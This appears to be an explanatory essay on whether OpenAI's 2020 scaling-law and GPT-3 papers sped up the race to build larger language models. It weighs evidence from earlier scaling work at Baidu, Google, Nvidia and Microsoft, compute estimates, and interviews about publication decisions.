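# Did publishing scaling laws and GPT-3 speed up the race to build larger language models?

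## What was published in 2020 and 2021, and what "accelerated" could mean

A large language model is a program that learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI published two papers about such models. The first, in January, gave formulas for how much a model improves with greater size or longer training. The second, in May, described GPT-3, a model ten times the size of any comparable one before it. Other developers, including DeepMind and Meta, later built models as large or larger, and many people hold the two papers responsible.

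There are roughly three views of what the papers did. The first is that they sped up a race to build bigger models. The second is that they changed little, because the race was already on. The third is that they mainly changed how developers used their computing power, by leading them to favor larger models over more training data. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what "sped up" means.

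### Measuring a model

Developers measure a model's size by its parameters, the numbers that training sets. They measure training text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During training, the model predicts a token, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make later predictions more accurate. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

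The rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND relates training compute (C) to the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, explains the six in an appendix. Passing one token through the model takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about six. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

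The count ignores attention, the part of the network that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because in models of that generation it used less than a tenth of the compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, points out that this shortcut may fail for models that read very long passages. D must also count every token the model processes in training, including repeats. It equals the size of the text collection only when training makes a single pass, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) treats as the standard case. GPT-3 did not quite fit that case, because its training went through Wikipedia more than three times and through less than half of the filtered web text.

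The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it can have an enormous parameter count and still take fairly little compute to train. That is why Brown and colleagues claimed their size record only among "non-sparse" models. It is also why Ben Cottier (2022) used a compute threshold when he traced how GPT-3's methods spread in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He defined a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense model that predicts text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train.

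### The papers

On 23 January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on a long series of training runs. Their smallest model had 768 parameters and their largest 1.5 billion, and the training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along smooth curves, to which they fitted three formulas:

- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, when the number of parameters is the bottleneck
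- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, when the amount of text is
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, when compute is, and the developer divides it well between size and data (C here is in petaflop/s-days, each worth 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations)

These are power laws, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the text by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%. These gains are small, but they continued at the same rate across the range of the experiments. A developer could therefore predict, before paying for a run, that using a thousand times the compute would lower the loss by about 29%. The network's proportions, such as the ratio of its depth to its width, had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues also derived a rule for dividing a compute budget, which put most of any increase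 into parameters.

Li and colleagues trace power laws of this kind back to work on language data from 2001. Kaplan and colleagues covered a far wider range of sizes and turned the curves into a planning tool. They acknowledged that they had no theory of why the laws held, and so no good way to tell where the laws would stop holding. Two of their formulas contradict each other when extended to roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as "many orders of magnitude away". The GPT-3 paper appeared four months after theirs, and the model's training compute, 3,640 petaflop/s-days, was within a factor of three of that point.

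The GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020. The largest dense models had grown from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, when Microsoft announced Turing-NLG. GPT-3 had 175 billion. It was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, starting at 125 million parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The scaling laws could have failed at this larger scale, but the loss followed the predicted curve over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations. Li and colleagues still find no consensus on how far a scaling law stays accurate beyond the data used to fit it.

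Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would make a model better at actual tasks. The GPT-3 paper addressed that question. Models were usually fine-tuned for a task, meaning they were trained further on thousands of examples of it. Brown and colleagues instead left the parameters unchanged and put worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, into the text that the model was to continue, a method called few-shot learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 71.2% right this way, compared with 60.5% for the best fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, it got 86.4% right, and the previous record was 68.0%.

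The results were uneven. On Natural Questions, another question set, GPT-3 scored 29.9% and the fine-tuned model scored 36.6%. On ANLI, a hard test of whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40%. A bug left some test material in the training data, but on the LAMBADA passages without this overlap GPT-3 scored 86.0%, close to its score on the full set.

The GPT-3 paper, published in May, reported the outcome of an expensive bet on the forecast in January's scaling laws paper. Kaplan and McCandlish worked on both, and the GPT-3 paper credits them with predicting that a giant model would continue to improve and with using the laws to guide decisions about size and data.

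Two follow-ups extended the laws beyond plain text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, October 2020) found similar curves for images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. Its formula adds a constant for the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, since no model could predict every pixel or word. This constant matters for forecasting because, as Barkeshli and colleagues find, a fit without it can understate the exponents by more than half. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, February 2021) measured how much training on English helps a model learn Python code from little data. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters, trained on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python, did as well as if it had seen about a thousand times as much Python and no English.

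### A model, a paper and access

"OpenAI released GPT-3" can refer to three separate events: training the model, publishing the paper, and giving outsiders access. OpenAI had trained the model before outsiders knew of it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's case studies, estimates that the paper came out about four months after it could have been ready. On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the paper, OpenAI (2020) opened a private trial of an online service. Approved customers sent in text and received the model's continuation, but they did not get the parameters. OpenAI said it kept them because it needed the revenue, few others could afford to run models so large, and it could cut off a customer who misused the service but could not recall a downloaded file. In September, after receiving tens of thousands of applications for the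 service, OpenAI (2020) separately licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

Publishing a paper, selling access to a model and releasing its parameters could each influence different people. A research director who reads the paper learns that the approach works and much about how to carry it out. An investor or chief executive is unlikely to read a long technical paper but can try the model through a trial account. A programmer who can download the parameters has less reason to train a rival model. If OpenAI had sold access without publishing the paper, its competitors would still have learned that such a model was possible, but they would have had to work out the method themselves.

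Some contemporary evidence suggests that the distinction mattered. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen says the paper met "remarkably little interest from researchers" and that the public noticed only once people could try the model. This is one observer's impression, but Branwen was following the subject closely.

### Three senses of "accelerated"

"Accelerated" could mean faster growth, where model size or training compute multiplies by more each year than before. It could mean earlier arrival, where models reach a given scale sooner than they would have otherwise, even if growth then continues at the old rate. It could also mean a shift toward parameters, where developers use more of their compute for model size and less for data.

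The table below illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose the largest model has 10 billion parameters in year 0, and both parameters and tokens double every year on the old trend. Each cell gives parameters and tokens in billions, then compute as a multiple of year 0.

| Year | Old trend | Faster growth | Earlier arrival | Shift toward parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 200 (×1) | 10 / 200 (×1) | 10 / 200 (×1) | 10 / 200 (×1) |
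| 1 | 20 / 400 (×4) | 30 / 600 (×9) | 40 / 800 (×16) | 40 / 200 (×4) |
| 2 | 40 / 800 (×16) | 90 / 1,800 (×81) | 80 / 1,600 (×64) | 80 / 400 (×16) |
| 3 | 80 / 1,600 (×64) | 270 / 5,400 (×729) | 160 / 3,200 (×256) | 160 / 800 (×64) |

Charts of model size normally use a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiplications, so the old trend is a straight line. Faster growth makes the line steeper from year 0. Earlier arrival raises the line once, after which it runs parallel to the old one, a year ahead. The shift toward parameters produces exactly the same parameter line as earlier arrival. You can distinguish them only on a chart of compute, because under the shift compute stays on the old trend while the ratio of tokens to parameters drops from 20 to 5.

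Real models show the swap in the last column. Brown and colleagues compare one of their smaller models, with 2.7 billion parameters, to RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million. Training the two took nearly the same amount of compute. OpenAI's model was more than seven times the size but was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for RoBERTa-Large.

Faster growth doesn't imply earlier arrival, because the two involve different comparisons. Anyone with a list of models can check whether growth was faster by comparing the years after the papers with the years before. Checking for earlier arrival requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its results to itself. If cheaper chips would have raised growth from doubling to tripling even without the papers, then growth is faster but the papers didn't make larger models arrive any earlier.

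Publication could also have sped up development without bending the trend line on the chart. Suppose developers were about to lose faith in size and stop building larger models for a year, and the papers dissuaded them. The chart would show the old straight line continuing, but every later model would have arrived a year earlier than without the papers. Such a loss of faith was conceivable in 2020. Brown and colleagues quote other researchers who argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", after a doubling in size had improved results on LAMBADA by only 1.5%. Branwen had also expected the gains to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters.

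### One history, no control group

Every laboratory with an internet connection could read the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers as soon as they were posted in 2020, so there is no group of developers who went without them and whose later models could serve as a comparison.

Any of several other changes would have produced more large models by 2022, even without the papers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chip, and the V100's successor, the A100, could be up to six times as efficient. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 (between $5 million and $33 million) and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, the replica that Meta published two years later. Free software for training large models was spreading, and some developers had sponsors who paid for their compute. Models were also already getting larger. Microsoft announced its 17-billion-parameter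 model three weeks after the scaling-law paper, too soon for the paper to have had much influence on it.

Two groups can also reach the same result independently, which Cottier calls multiple discovery. If another laboratory was close to finding the scaling laws or building its own GPT-3, publication could have brought later models forward only by the time that laboratory still needed. If nobody was close, the effect could have been much larger. The list of models that followed looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what developers wrote about why they built their models.

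## The case that publication sped up the race

Some of the people who wrote the two OpenAI papers later argued that results like theirs had led other organizations to build large models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) says many institutions had started producing such models "in response to the predictability afforded by scaling laws", and because the models could be used in products that earn money, such as search engines. The paper came from Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Its co-authors include Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the scaling-law paper, and Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who led the GPT-3 paper.

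Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models and make the spending easier to justify inside a big institution. In their account, most research projects require a company to commit an open-ended sum for an uncertain result. With a scaling law, a developer can calculate the resources a given result requires and compare their cost with the result's value.

These authors knew the field well, and a company that presents itself as cautious about AI gains little by saying that its founders' work encouraged a race. But they inferred other institutions' motives from the logic of the investment and from when the models appeared, without interviewing anyone at those institutions.

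### What a forecast is worth

Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size has an exponent of 0.076, so ten times as many parameters cuts the loss by about 16% (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84), and a hundred times as many cuts it by about 30%.

OpenAI took a step of roughly that size when it went from GPT-2, its 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. For the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, their formula gives a loss of about 2.30 at the smaller size and 1.60 at the larger, assuming there is enough text to train on. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of 10%, and 1.60 to 20%. Anyone with the formula could predict, before paying to train the larger model, that it would give the right token about twice the probability.

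Companies pay for compute, though, and a larger model also needs more text. By the compute formula, spending ten times as much on compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and spending a hundred times as much lowers it by 21%. The improvement appeals to managers because it is dependable, even if it may look small for the money. An invented example shows how much that dependability can matter.

Suppose a training run costs $12 million, which is Rethink Priorities' estimate for GPT-3's final run. Suppose also that the model will be worth $30 million to the company if it improves as hoped, and nothing if it doesn't. The run is worth paying for only if the chance of success is above 40%. A manager with an enthusiastic research team but no data might put the chance at 25%, which makes the expected loss $4.5 million. If a published forecast raises that estimate to 80%, the same run has an expected gain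 of $12 million.

The company can also test a forecast with little compute. Training the smallest of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper took about 1/1,400 of the compute used for the largest. A team can train a few models of that size and check whether their losses fall on the predicted curve. If they do, the team can show the chart to whoever controls the budget, rather than asking for money on a hunch that a larger model will be better.

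There is one reported case of an investor hearing this pitch. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), a summary of an interview with Microsoft's chief executive, OpenAI's Sam Altman came to Nadella in 2019 and cited the scaling-law paper as evidence that large language models could work. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. If the summary has the order of events right, the story supports the de-risking argument by showing that scaling laws can help persuade an investor. But the paper did not come out until January 2020, so Altman would have been using unpublished results, and the story does not show that publication had any effect.

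### The gap between loss and usefulness

The $30 million in the example depends on what the model can do, but a scaling law predicts only its loss. Ganguli and colleagues regard this as a serious limit, and the "surprise" in their title refers to it. Particular abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, so the loss curve can't be used to predict where the jumps will come. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13 billion model got 8% and the 175 billion model got 80%. Gopher, a later DeepMind model, shows a similar jump on a set of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing scores 25%. Its versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

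Ganguli and colleagues reply that a lower loss goes with better performance on average across many tasks. The owner of a search engine can't tell in advance which queries a larger model will improve, but can expect an improvement overall. The researchers also tested one commercial use, recommending products or content, and found that larger language models did better at it with very little training for the task. The loss is therefore a much better guide for a company whose product draws on many abilities at once than for one that needs a specific ability, such as reliable arithmetic.

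The GPT-3 paper closed part of this gap. It reported task scores for all eight model sizes, so a rival could look up roughly how large a model had to be to add three-digit numbers.

### Proof that it works

Publication could also have sped up the race by making large models a less risky investment. Before GPT-3, a company that wanted to train a model with 100 billion parameters had to bet that the scaling curves would hold at that size and that the model would be useful. Afterwards, it only had to bet that it could repeat what OpenAI had done.

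Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher who also co-wrote the Anthropic paper, made this argument two months after GPT-3 appeared. His July 2020 post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, uses "overhang" to mean a situation in which people could already build a powerful system but haven't, because nobody has realized that it is possible. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so a billion-dollar language model would have taken about 1% of that. Jones thought the companies already had the money and their executives only had to stop treating language models as blue-sky research. He expected GPT-3 to be "the trigger for 100x larger projects" at companies like Google and Facebook within months.

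Gwern Branwen, commenting under the post, agreed that rivals could easily afford it but thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions". Branwen said that Google's researchers were too focused on products, and that DeepMind's leaders expected to build intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a model. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen's essay from the same year, also predicted that few organizations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

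Neither forecast held up well. Nine months later Jones wrote, in a comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". No one had announced a project with close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones had assumed that others would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had, and found that the people with the budgets were much harder to convince. But by 2022 Branwen was describing a large shift in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, noting that several organizations had built their own GPT-3s and that DeepMind and Google were making scale a priority.

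Ganguli and colleagues' timeline shows that about a year after GPT-3, developers began announcing a cluster of dense models with between 100 billion and 530 billion parameters. The models came from AI21 Labs in Israel, Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China, Naver in South Korea, DeepMind in Britain, and Google and a Microsoft–Nvidia partnership in the United States. Ganguli and colleagues take the cluster as a sign of strong economic incentives and of the prestige of announcing a very large model.

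The size of these models fits the proof-of-feasibility argument better than it fits Jones's forecast. GPT-3 showed that a model with 175 billion parameters was worth building. A company that wanted to go a hundred times further had only the scaling laws to rely on, and Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their formulas would start to contradict each other not far beyond GPT-3's compute. On this reading, a demonstration encourages rivals to match its scale much more than to exceed it.

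### The paper as the risky release

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's parameters, partly to prevent misuse, but published the paper. Some people thought this was the wrong way round. Toby Shevlane recorded their worry in interviews between 2019 and 2021 for *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), his Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work.

Connor Leahy was the bluntest critic. He was a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose collective of researchers who build language models and give them away. Leahy told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", and that this attitude had usefully held back progress. He said OpenAI had "torched all of that" by publishing. He compared GPT-3 to the atomic bomb, whose only real secret, according to an old saying, was that it was possible. He estimated that 99.9% of the harm from GPT-3 came at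 "the moment the paper was published."

Leahy was trying to build a free copy of GPT-3 when he said this. That is consistent if he is right that the damage came from people learning that the method works, because a copy adds little once everyone knows that. He also wanted safety researchers to have a model they could examine. His project also shows that publication could speed up only those developers who had the hardware or the money to buy it. EleutherAI's members had read the GPT-3 paper and had the engineering skill, but they couldn't get enough chips. In February 2022, almost two years after the paper, their largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

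Staff at OpenAI had worried about this too. One employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the company had held the GPT-3 paper back because of concerns about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Cameron thought the delay was too short to matter much, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count". The team also set out to write "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and discussion of weaknesses, and skipped the usual blog post. Shevlane heard that OpenAI had delayed the scaling-law papers as well.

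A second employee, Robin, listed what the staff had weighed before publishing the scaling laws. One concern was that companies or governments might invest more in compute, "accelerating racing". In favor of publishing, the laws could make the field more rigorous, because researchers would know roughly what loss to expect from an experiment, and this rigor might help safety. Robin added that the authors had a career interest in publishing. The staff found such arguments hard to settle in the abstract.

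These interviews show that people inside OpenAI worried enough about a race to change when and how they published, though their fear could have been mistaken. Shevlane concluded that OpenAI had detailed control over how customers used the model but no control over what other laboratories did with the ideas.

### What each holder thinks sped up

People who share the broad view differ on what the papers accelerated. Leahy thinks researchers' contempt for scaling was delaying more capable AI, and that the GPT-3 paper ended the delay.

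Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2020, puts more weight on how the papers changed the direction of research. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results. "Scaling laws, GPT-3, and suddenly everyone realized we should scale," he said. He said companies loved scaling because it was a "very low-risk way" to invest, whereas open-ended research might produce nothing. But he thinks scaling crowded out other work, until there were more companies than ideas. If so, the papers brought larger models sooner but may have delayed discoveries from the neglected research, so they could have sped up AI as a whole less than they sped up the growth of models.

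According to OnMSFT, Nadella told *Wired* that he "became a believer" with GPT-3, when the model turned out to be good at writing code even though OpenAI had not trained it only for that. His account is good evidence that a working model can change an executive's mind, but weak evidence about the effect of publication, because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and would have learned about GPT-3 without a public paper.

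Writers concerned with AI safety tend to make the strongest claims. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, argues that the scaling laws "derisked" training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies would have had no appetite for such spending without them. By this argument, the laws were necessary for the most expensive models, but perhaps not for the first copies of GPT-3, which came much earlier and cost so much less that a company might have built one on a hunch. The blogger also concedes that all this might have happened anyway. *Just Pivot to AI*, a forum post, says people should have kept the power of scale secret and calls it very unethical to have risked spreading it. It describes an arms race that more competitors join as the secret gets out, with governments likely to follow.

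### What the view predicts

If publication sped up the race, language models should rise above their earlier growth trend after 2020, through either faster growth or a single jump in size, once rivals have had time to plan and train their models. The change should also be larger for language models than for systems that recognize images or play games, whose developers could buy the same new chips but had no GPT-3 to copy. This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also published scaling laws for images and video in October 2020.

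If publication sped up the race, the projects behind the later models should have started after the scaling laws were published in January 2020 or GPT-3 in May, and the people who proposed them should have cited one or the other when they asked for money. Organizations that had shown little interest in scale should have changed their plans the most. Microsoft and Nvidia should have changed less, because they were already building very large models.

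If a rival was already well into building a model of GPT-3's size before May 2020, that would be strong evidence against the view that publication sped up the race. The rival would have reached that scale without the GPT-3 paper, and its own announcement could have given everyone else the same proof soon afterwards.

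## The case that publication changed little

People who think the two papers changed little argue that the race had already begun. Before January 2020, researchers could predict the gains from scale and were building larger and larger models. They add that GPT-3 led to little escalation at first, because other developers matched its size but hardly exceeded it.

### Scaling laws before OpenAI's

The Chinese search company Baidu published scaling laws two years before OpenAI did. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of the same data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of data. In language modeling, doubling the text lowered the loss by about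 4.5%, compared with about 6% in the formula Kaplan and colleagues later published at OpenAI. Better network designs lowered the error but didn't make it fall faster as the data grew.

Baidu's researchers also wrote that designing better networks often depends on "unreliable epiphany". They called adding data and compute a "lower-risk complement" because a developer has more control over the result. The curves could help a company budget for the compute it needed to reach a given accuracy. Ganguli and colleagues credited scaling laws with reducing risk in much the same way in 2022, when the argument was already at least four years old.

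In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, published a formula that covers size and data together. Leaving out a correction for very small models, it is:

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. The first term is the error from having too little data, and the second is the error from having too small a model. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Enlarging only the model shrinks only the second term, so the gains run out.

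Training compute is roughly proportional to m × n, and Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out which combination of m and n reaches a given error with the least compute. In their solution, the first two terms of the formula stay in a fixed ratio, so model size and data have to grow together. To test their forecasts, they fitted the formula to small models and small samples from a collection of Wikipedia articles, and it predicted the loss for larger models and samples with an average error of 0.5%.

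These were real scaling laws, but the range they covered would have reassured few people about to spend millions of dollars on training a model. Rosenfeld and colleagues' largest language model had 41 million parameters, and GPT-3 is more than 4,000 times that size. Kaplan and colleagues tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which reduced the gap to a little over a hundredfold.

### Large models before GPT-3

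Google had built a model with 137 billion parameters by January 2017. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described the model and stated a goal of reaching a trillion parameters and a trillion words of text. It was a mixture-of-experts model, with about 131,000 small networks, called experts, and another network that chose a handful of them for each word. A version with 68 billion parameters predicted text better, possibly because the full model spread its training over too many experts. Google clearly wanted enormous models in 2017, but the full model needed little computation for its size. It did about 8 million multiplications per word, some 20,000 times fewer than GPT-3 does per token.

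OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* then drew wide attention to how quickly the compute used in the largest training runs was growing, reporting that it had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, and three larger dense models came out over the next 12 months. The table compares them with GPT-3, using the rule C ≈ 6ND to estimate compute. The estimate for T5 is half what the rule gives because each token passes through only one of the model's two halves.

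| Model | Developer | First published | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 0.8 × 10²² |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 157 billion | 1.6 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 31 × 10²² |

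*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced T5, compared ways to use four times as much compute. The baseline model had 220 million parameters and scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Training it for four times as long raised the score to 74.7, doubling both its size and its training time raised it to 77.2, and making it four times larger raised it to 78.0. The team then trained an 11-billion-parameter version, which set records on 18 of 24 tasks, and named its size as the most important ingredient.

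### Megatron-LM

In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) at Nvidia, the GPU maker, wanted to train models too large for one GPU's memory. They could fit a model with 1.2 billion parameters on one GPU. A larger model had to be split across several GPUs, which lose much of their speed if they keep stopping to exchange results.

Megatron-LM divides each layer of the network among several GPUs. One part of a layer multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies them by a second table. Each GPU gets some columns of the first table and the matching rows of the second, so it can do all three steps alone, and the GPUs add up their results only at the end. Splitting the first table by rows would require the GPUs to exchange results before the nonlinear step, because applying the function to a sum differs from summing the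 function's outputs. The other part of the layer, attention, already consists of separate units, so each GPU takes some of them.

Eight GPUs held one copy of the 8.3-billion-parameter model, and 64 copies trained in parallel on different text. The 512 GPUs ran at about three-quarters of the speed they would have reached if communication took no time. At the speed Nvidia reported, the run took about nine days. The model scored 66.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, up from the previous record of 63.2%.

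Enlarging a model was not always enough to improve it. Researchers had found that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, got worse when they enlarged it beyond 336 million parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues then changed the order of two operations inside each layer, and the model kept improving as it grew to 3.9 billion parameters.

Megatron-LM described its work as providing tools for "another step forward in this trend" and called further growth a promising direction for research. Megatron-LM can't be an effect of the scaling-law paper, because it came out four months earlier. Even its revised version of March 2020 doesn't cite Kaplan and colleagues.

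### Turing-NLG

Microsoft trained a model twice the size of Nvidia's with the help of its memory-saving software, ZeRO. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, whose subtitle already included the phrase "Trillion Parameter Models", showed how training uses memory. Each parameter typically takes up 16 bytes during training: two for the parameter, two for the latest correction to it, and 12 for records that the training method keeps. GPT-2 therefore needs at least 24 gigabytes in training, although its parameters fill only three. Ordinarily, when GPUs split the text between them, each one still stores all of this data. With ZeRO, each GPU stores only part of it and fetches the rest when needed.

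With this method, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes of memory on each of 1,024 GPUs, and Nvidia already sold chips with that much. Training the model would still have taken more than a year. In a revision from May 2020, shortly before GPT-3 came out, Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote that models of that size "will inevitably happen". They had also run models of up to 170 billion parameters, almost GPT-3's size, on 400 GPUs, but only to measure speed and memory use.

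Microsoft must have started work on its 17-billion-parameter model, Turing-NLG, before the scaling-law paper came out. The post that announced the model, *Turing-NLG* (2020), is dated both 10 and 13 February, 18 and 21 days after the paper. If the developers used 256 GPUs throughout, as the post implies, training would have taken at least 17 days at the speed Rajbhandari and colleagues report. They also trained the model further on about four million examples of summarization and had people grade its answers. They used Megatron-LM's software to divide the model over four GPUs, and they copied Megatron-LM's training schedule so that people could compare the two models.

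In Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* post, the developers said they were "following the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results". They also argued that one large model serving many tasks is more efficient than a new model for each, partly because a larger model needs fewer examples to learn a task. This was part of GPT-3's appeal too, but Microsoft made the argument publicly three months before GPT-3 was published. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and may have seen its results privately, so the dates rule out an effect of publication but not OpenAI's influence.

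Knowledge of scaling also spread when researchers changed jobs. Sharan Narang, Yanqi Zhou and Mostofa Patwary helped write Baidu's scaling paper. Narang and Zhou later helped write Google's T5 paper, and Patwary helped write Nvidia's Megatron-LM paper. Google and Nvidia therefore had researchers who had measured scaling laws themselves before OpenAI published any.

### What followed GPT-3

By the end of March 2022, almost two years after the GPT-3 paper, developers had repeatedly matched GPT-3, but nobody had published a far larger dense model. The projects a hundred times larger that Andy Jones expected within months had not appeared. If the scaling laws had convinced companies that more compute would reliably produce a better model, some of them should have scaled up much further.

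The largest exception was Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Nvidia and Microsoft built it by combining Megatron-LM with DeepSpeed, the software library that contains ZeRO. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) says the work "continues the trend of large-scale language modeling". The biggest dense model of the period came from two companies that were already enlarging their models before OpenAI published its scaling laws.

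The two halves of this case are in some tension. The largest dense models grew elevenfold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG but only threefold in the 17 months after GPT-3, which is surprisingly slow if the race was already under way and publication changed nothing. One explanation is that OpenAI had jumped ahead and its rivals needed time to catch up. At the pace set between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model would have been due around July 2021, and Nvidia and Microsoft announced theirs that October. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the dates are consistent with rivals continuing at about their old speed.

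There are also reasons to doubt that so little followed publication. DeepMind had trained its 280-billion-parameter Gopher by December 2020 but did not announce it for a year, so a list of published models understates what companies were doing. A developer could also use more compute to train on more data, or to make a model more useful to customers, without adding parameters. The absence of giant models is evidence only against the strongest version of the view that publication sped up the race. If several companies would otherwise have built a copy of GPT-3 only years later, publication still made models of that size arrive earlier.

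### Shared causes

People who hold this view point to changes that could have produced both GPT-3 and its successors.

One of these changes was the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. All four models in the table use it. Most of the earlier language models at Baidu and Google were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

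Chips and software were improving too. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues often ran out of GPU memory and noted that dividing a model among chips would require significant changes to their software. By February 2020, developers could download free software for this. Microsoft promised "the ability to train 100-billion-parameter models" in *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, published alongside its Turing-NLG post. Nvidia announced its faster A100 chip two weeks before the GPT-3 paper came out.

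Google and Microsoft also had the money to train large language models and uses for them. Google trained T5 on machines with 1,024 of its own chips, and Microsoft was already building its language models into Bing and Office.

These changes better explain why companies could build a model like GPT-3 than why they chose to. As Jones argued, the largest companies already had the money and lacked only the conviction. With cheaper chips and free software, a company needs less conviction, but someone still has to approve the project.

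### A trend or a bet

The main reply to this view is that many groups were training larger models, but few had staked millions of dollars on scale alone. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. At the same price per operation, Megatron-LM would have cost about $300,000, Turing-NLG about $600,000 and T5 a little over $1 million. Nvidia and Microsoft were also demonstrating their training software, and Google was comparing training methods, so each could have learned something useful even if its largest model had disappointed.

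In May 2020, Microsoft's researchers had software that could run a model of nearly GPT-3's size, but a training run with as much compute as GPT-3's would have taken about eight months on their 400 GPUs. Microsoft also owned a much larger cluster, and OpenAI used part of it to train GPT-3.

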